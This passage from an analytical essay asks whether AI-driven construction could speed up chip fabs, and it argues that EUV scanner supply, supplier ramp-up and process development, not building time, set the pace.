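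The supply of EUV scanners limits how many new fabs can be equipped each year. As a rough illustration with round numbers, suppose a fab starts 25,000 wafers a month and exposes each one 20 times with EUV, and one scanner manages 50,000 exposures a month. The fab needs ten scanners, so ASML's 65 a year would equip six or seven such fabs if none went to existing plants. Robots that put up buildings in six months would not change that number, though they would let each company wait to break ground until its scanners were nearly ready.

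Assembly takes up less than half of the wait for a scanner. The Samsung engineer says assembly takes four to five months and delivery takes 12 to 18, so a customer waits 7 to 14 months before assembly begins. By Little's law, a company that makes 65 scanners a year and spends four and a half months assembling each one has about 24 in assembly at once. Making 200 a year at the same pace would require 75 in assembly at once. ASML would need more assembly space and people, and its suppliers would have to make about three times as many lenses, mirrors and lasers.

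The engineer would take an increase from 65 scanners to more than 200 within two years as evidence that AI could speed up chipmaking after all. That increase would require growth of about 75 percent a year. Other industries have grown at similar rates when demand suddenly rose, according to figures Denain and Rivière compiled to judge how fast robot production could grow.

| Product | Yearly growth in output before the shock | Yearly growth after it |
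|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells, United States and EU, war in Ukraine | About none | 70 percent |
| Fighter planes, United States, Second World War | 25 percent | 180 percent |
| Synthetic rubber, United States, Second World War | About none | 365 percent |

These examples make a tripling in two years conceivable, but a scanner is far more complex than a shell. American companies built many of the wartime planes in converted car factories, but no other industry has idle plants that could make EUV optics. Even with massive government funding, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build up from almost nothing. AI could help suppliers find faulty parts and design faster production lines, but the suppliers would still have to build those lines.

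If ASML added enough capacity to deliver a scanner within six months of an order, a company could order one on the day it broke ground, and the scanner would arrive just as the robots finished the building. The automated schedule would then take 10.5 months from the first commitment instead of 28.5. Counting from that commitment, faster scanner delivery would save more than twice as much time as the robots do.

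Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggested that companies might struggle to expand EUV production but could make many more chips with larger features. Fabs for these older processes don't need ASML's EUV scanners and are faster to build. VerWey's average build time, mostly for older processes, was 22 months. The same amount of computing would take more electricity and more wafers. This could be acceptable if robots and power were cheap, but it would add computing capacity without adding leading-edge chips.

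### Whether a different kind of fab would be faster

All these tests are based on a fab much like today's, with a stiff concrete building, a large cleanroom and thousands of tools. The Samsung engineer says some discoveries would change the conclusion, including a new way to print patterns without EUV. Superhuman AI might well redesign the factory instead of building the old design faster.

One design would put the tools in sealed modules, built and tested in a factory before delivery. The modules could stand in a fairly ordinary industrial building. Suppose this cut construction from six months to three and installation from two months to one. With half a month for trials and two months for packaging and the life test, production would start after six and a half months instead of ten and a half. The lithography modules would still need a floor that hardly moves, and another factory would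 have to make all the modules in advance.

A new kind of fab also needs a new process, or at least tests showing that the existing one works in it. ASML delivered prototype EUV scanners in 2006, and the technology entered volume production 13 years later. Even if AI had cut those 13 years to three, this step would have taken longer than the 27 months a company would need to build a conventional fab by matching the best times yet achieved. AI could do much of the design work in days, but engineers would still have to build prototypes, run wafers on them and see how the parts wear.

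Forethought goes much further in its third stage, in which tiny machines copy themselves. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought treats days or weeks as a limit on how fast machines could eventually multiply. Animal brains also grow quickly, but Forethought concedes that a fruit fly's brain cannot run many kinds of software the way a chip can. The comparison shows that nature can build complicated things fast, but not how to build a factory that makes processors.

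The benefit of a new design would therefore come late. If it took three years to develop and saved four months per fab, a company that built one fab after another would have to build nine to make up the time. Building dozens side by side would not make it up any sooner, because each batch would still open only four months earlier. Customers who needed chips within three years would have to get them from conventional fabs.
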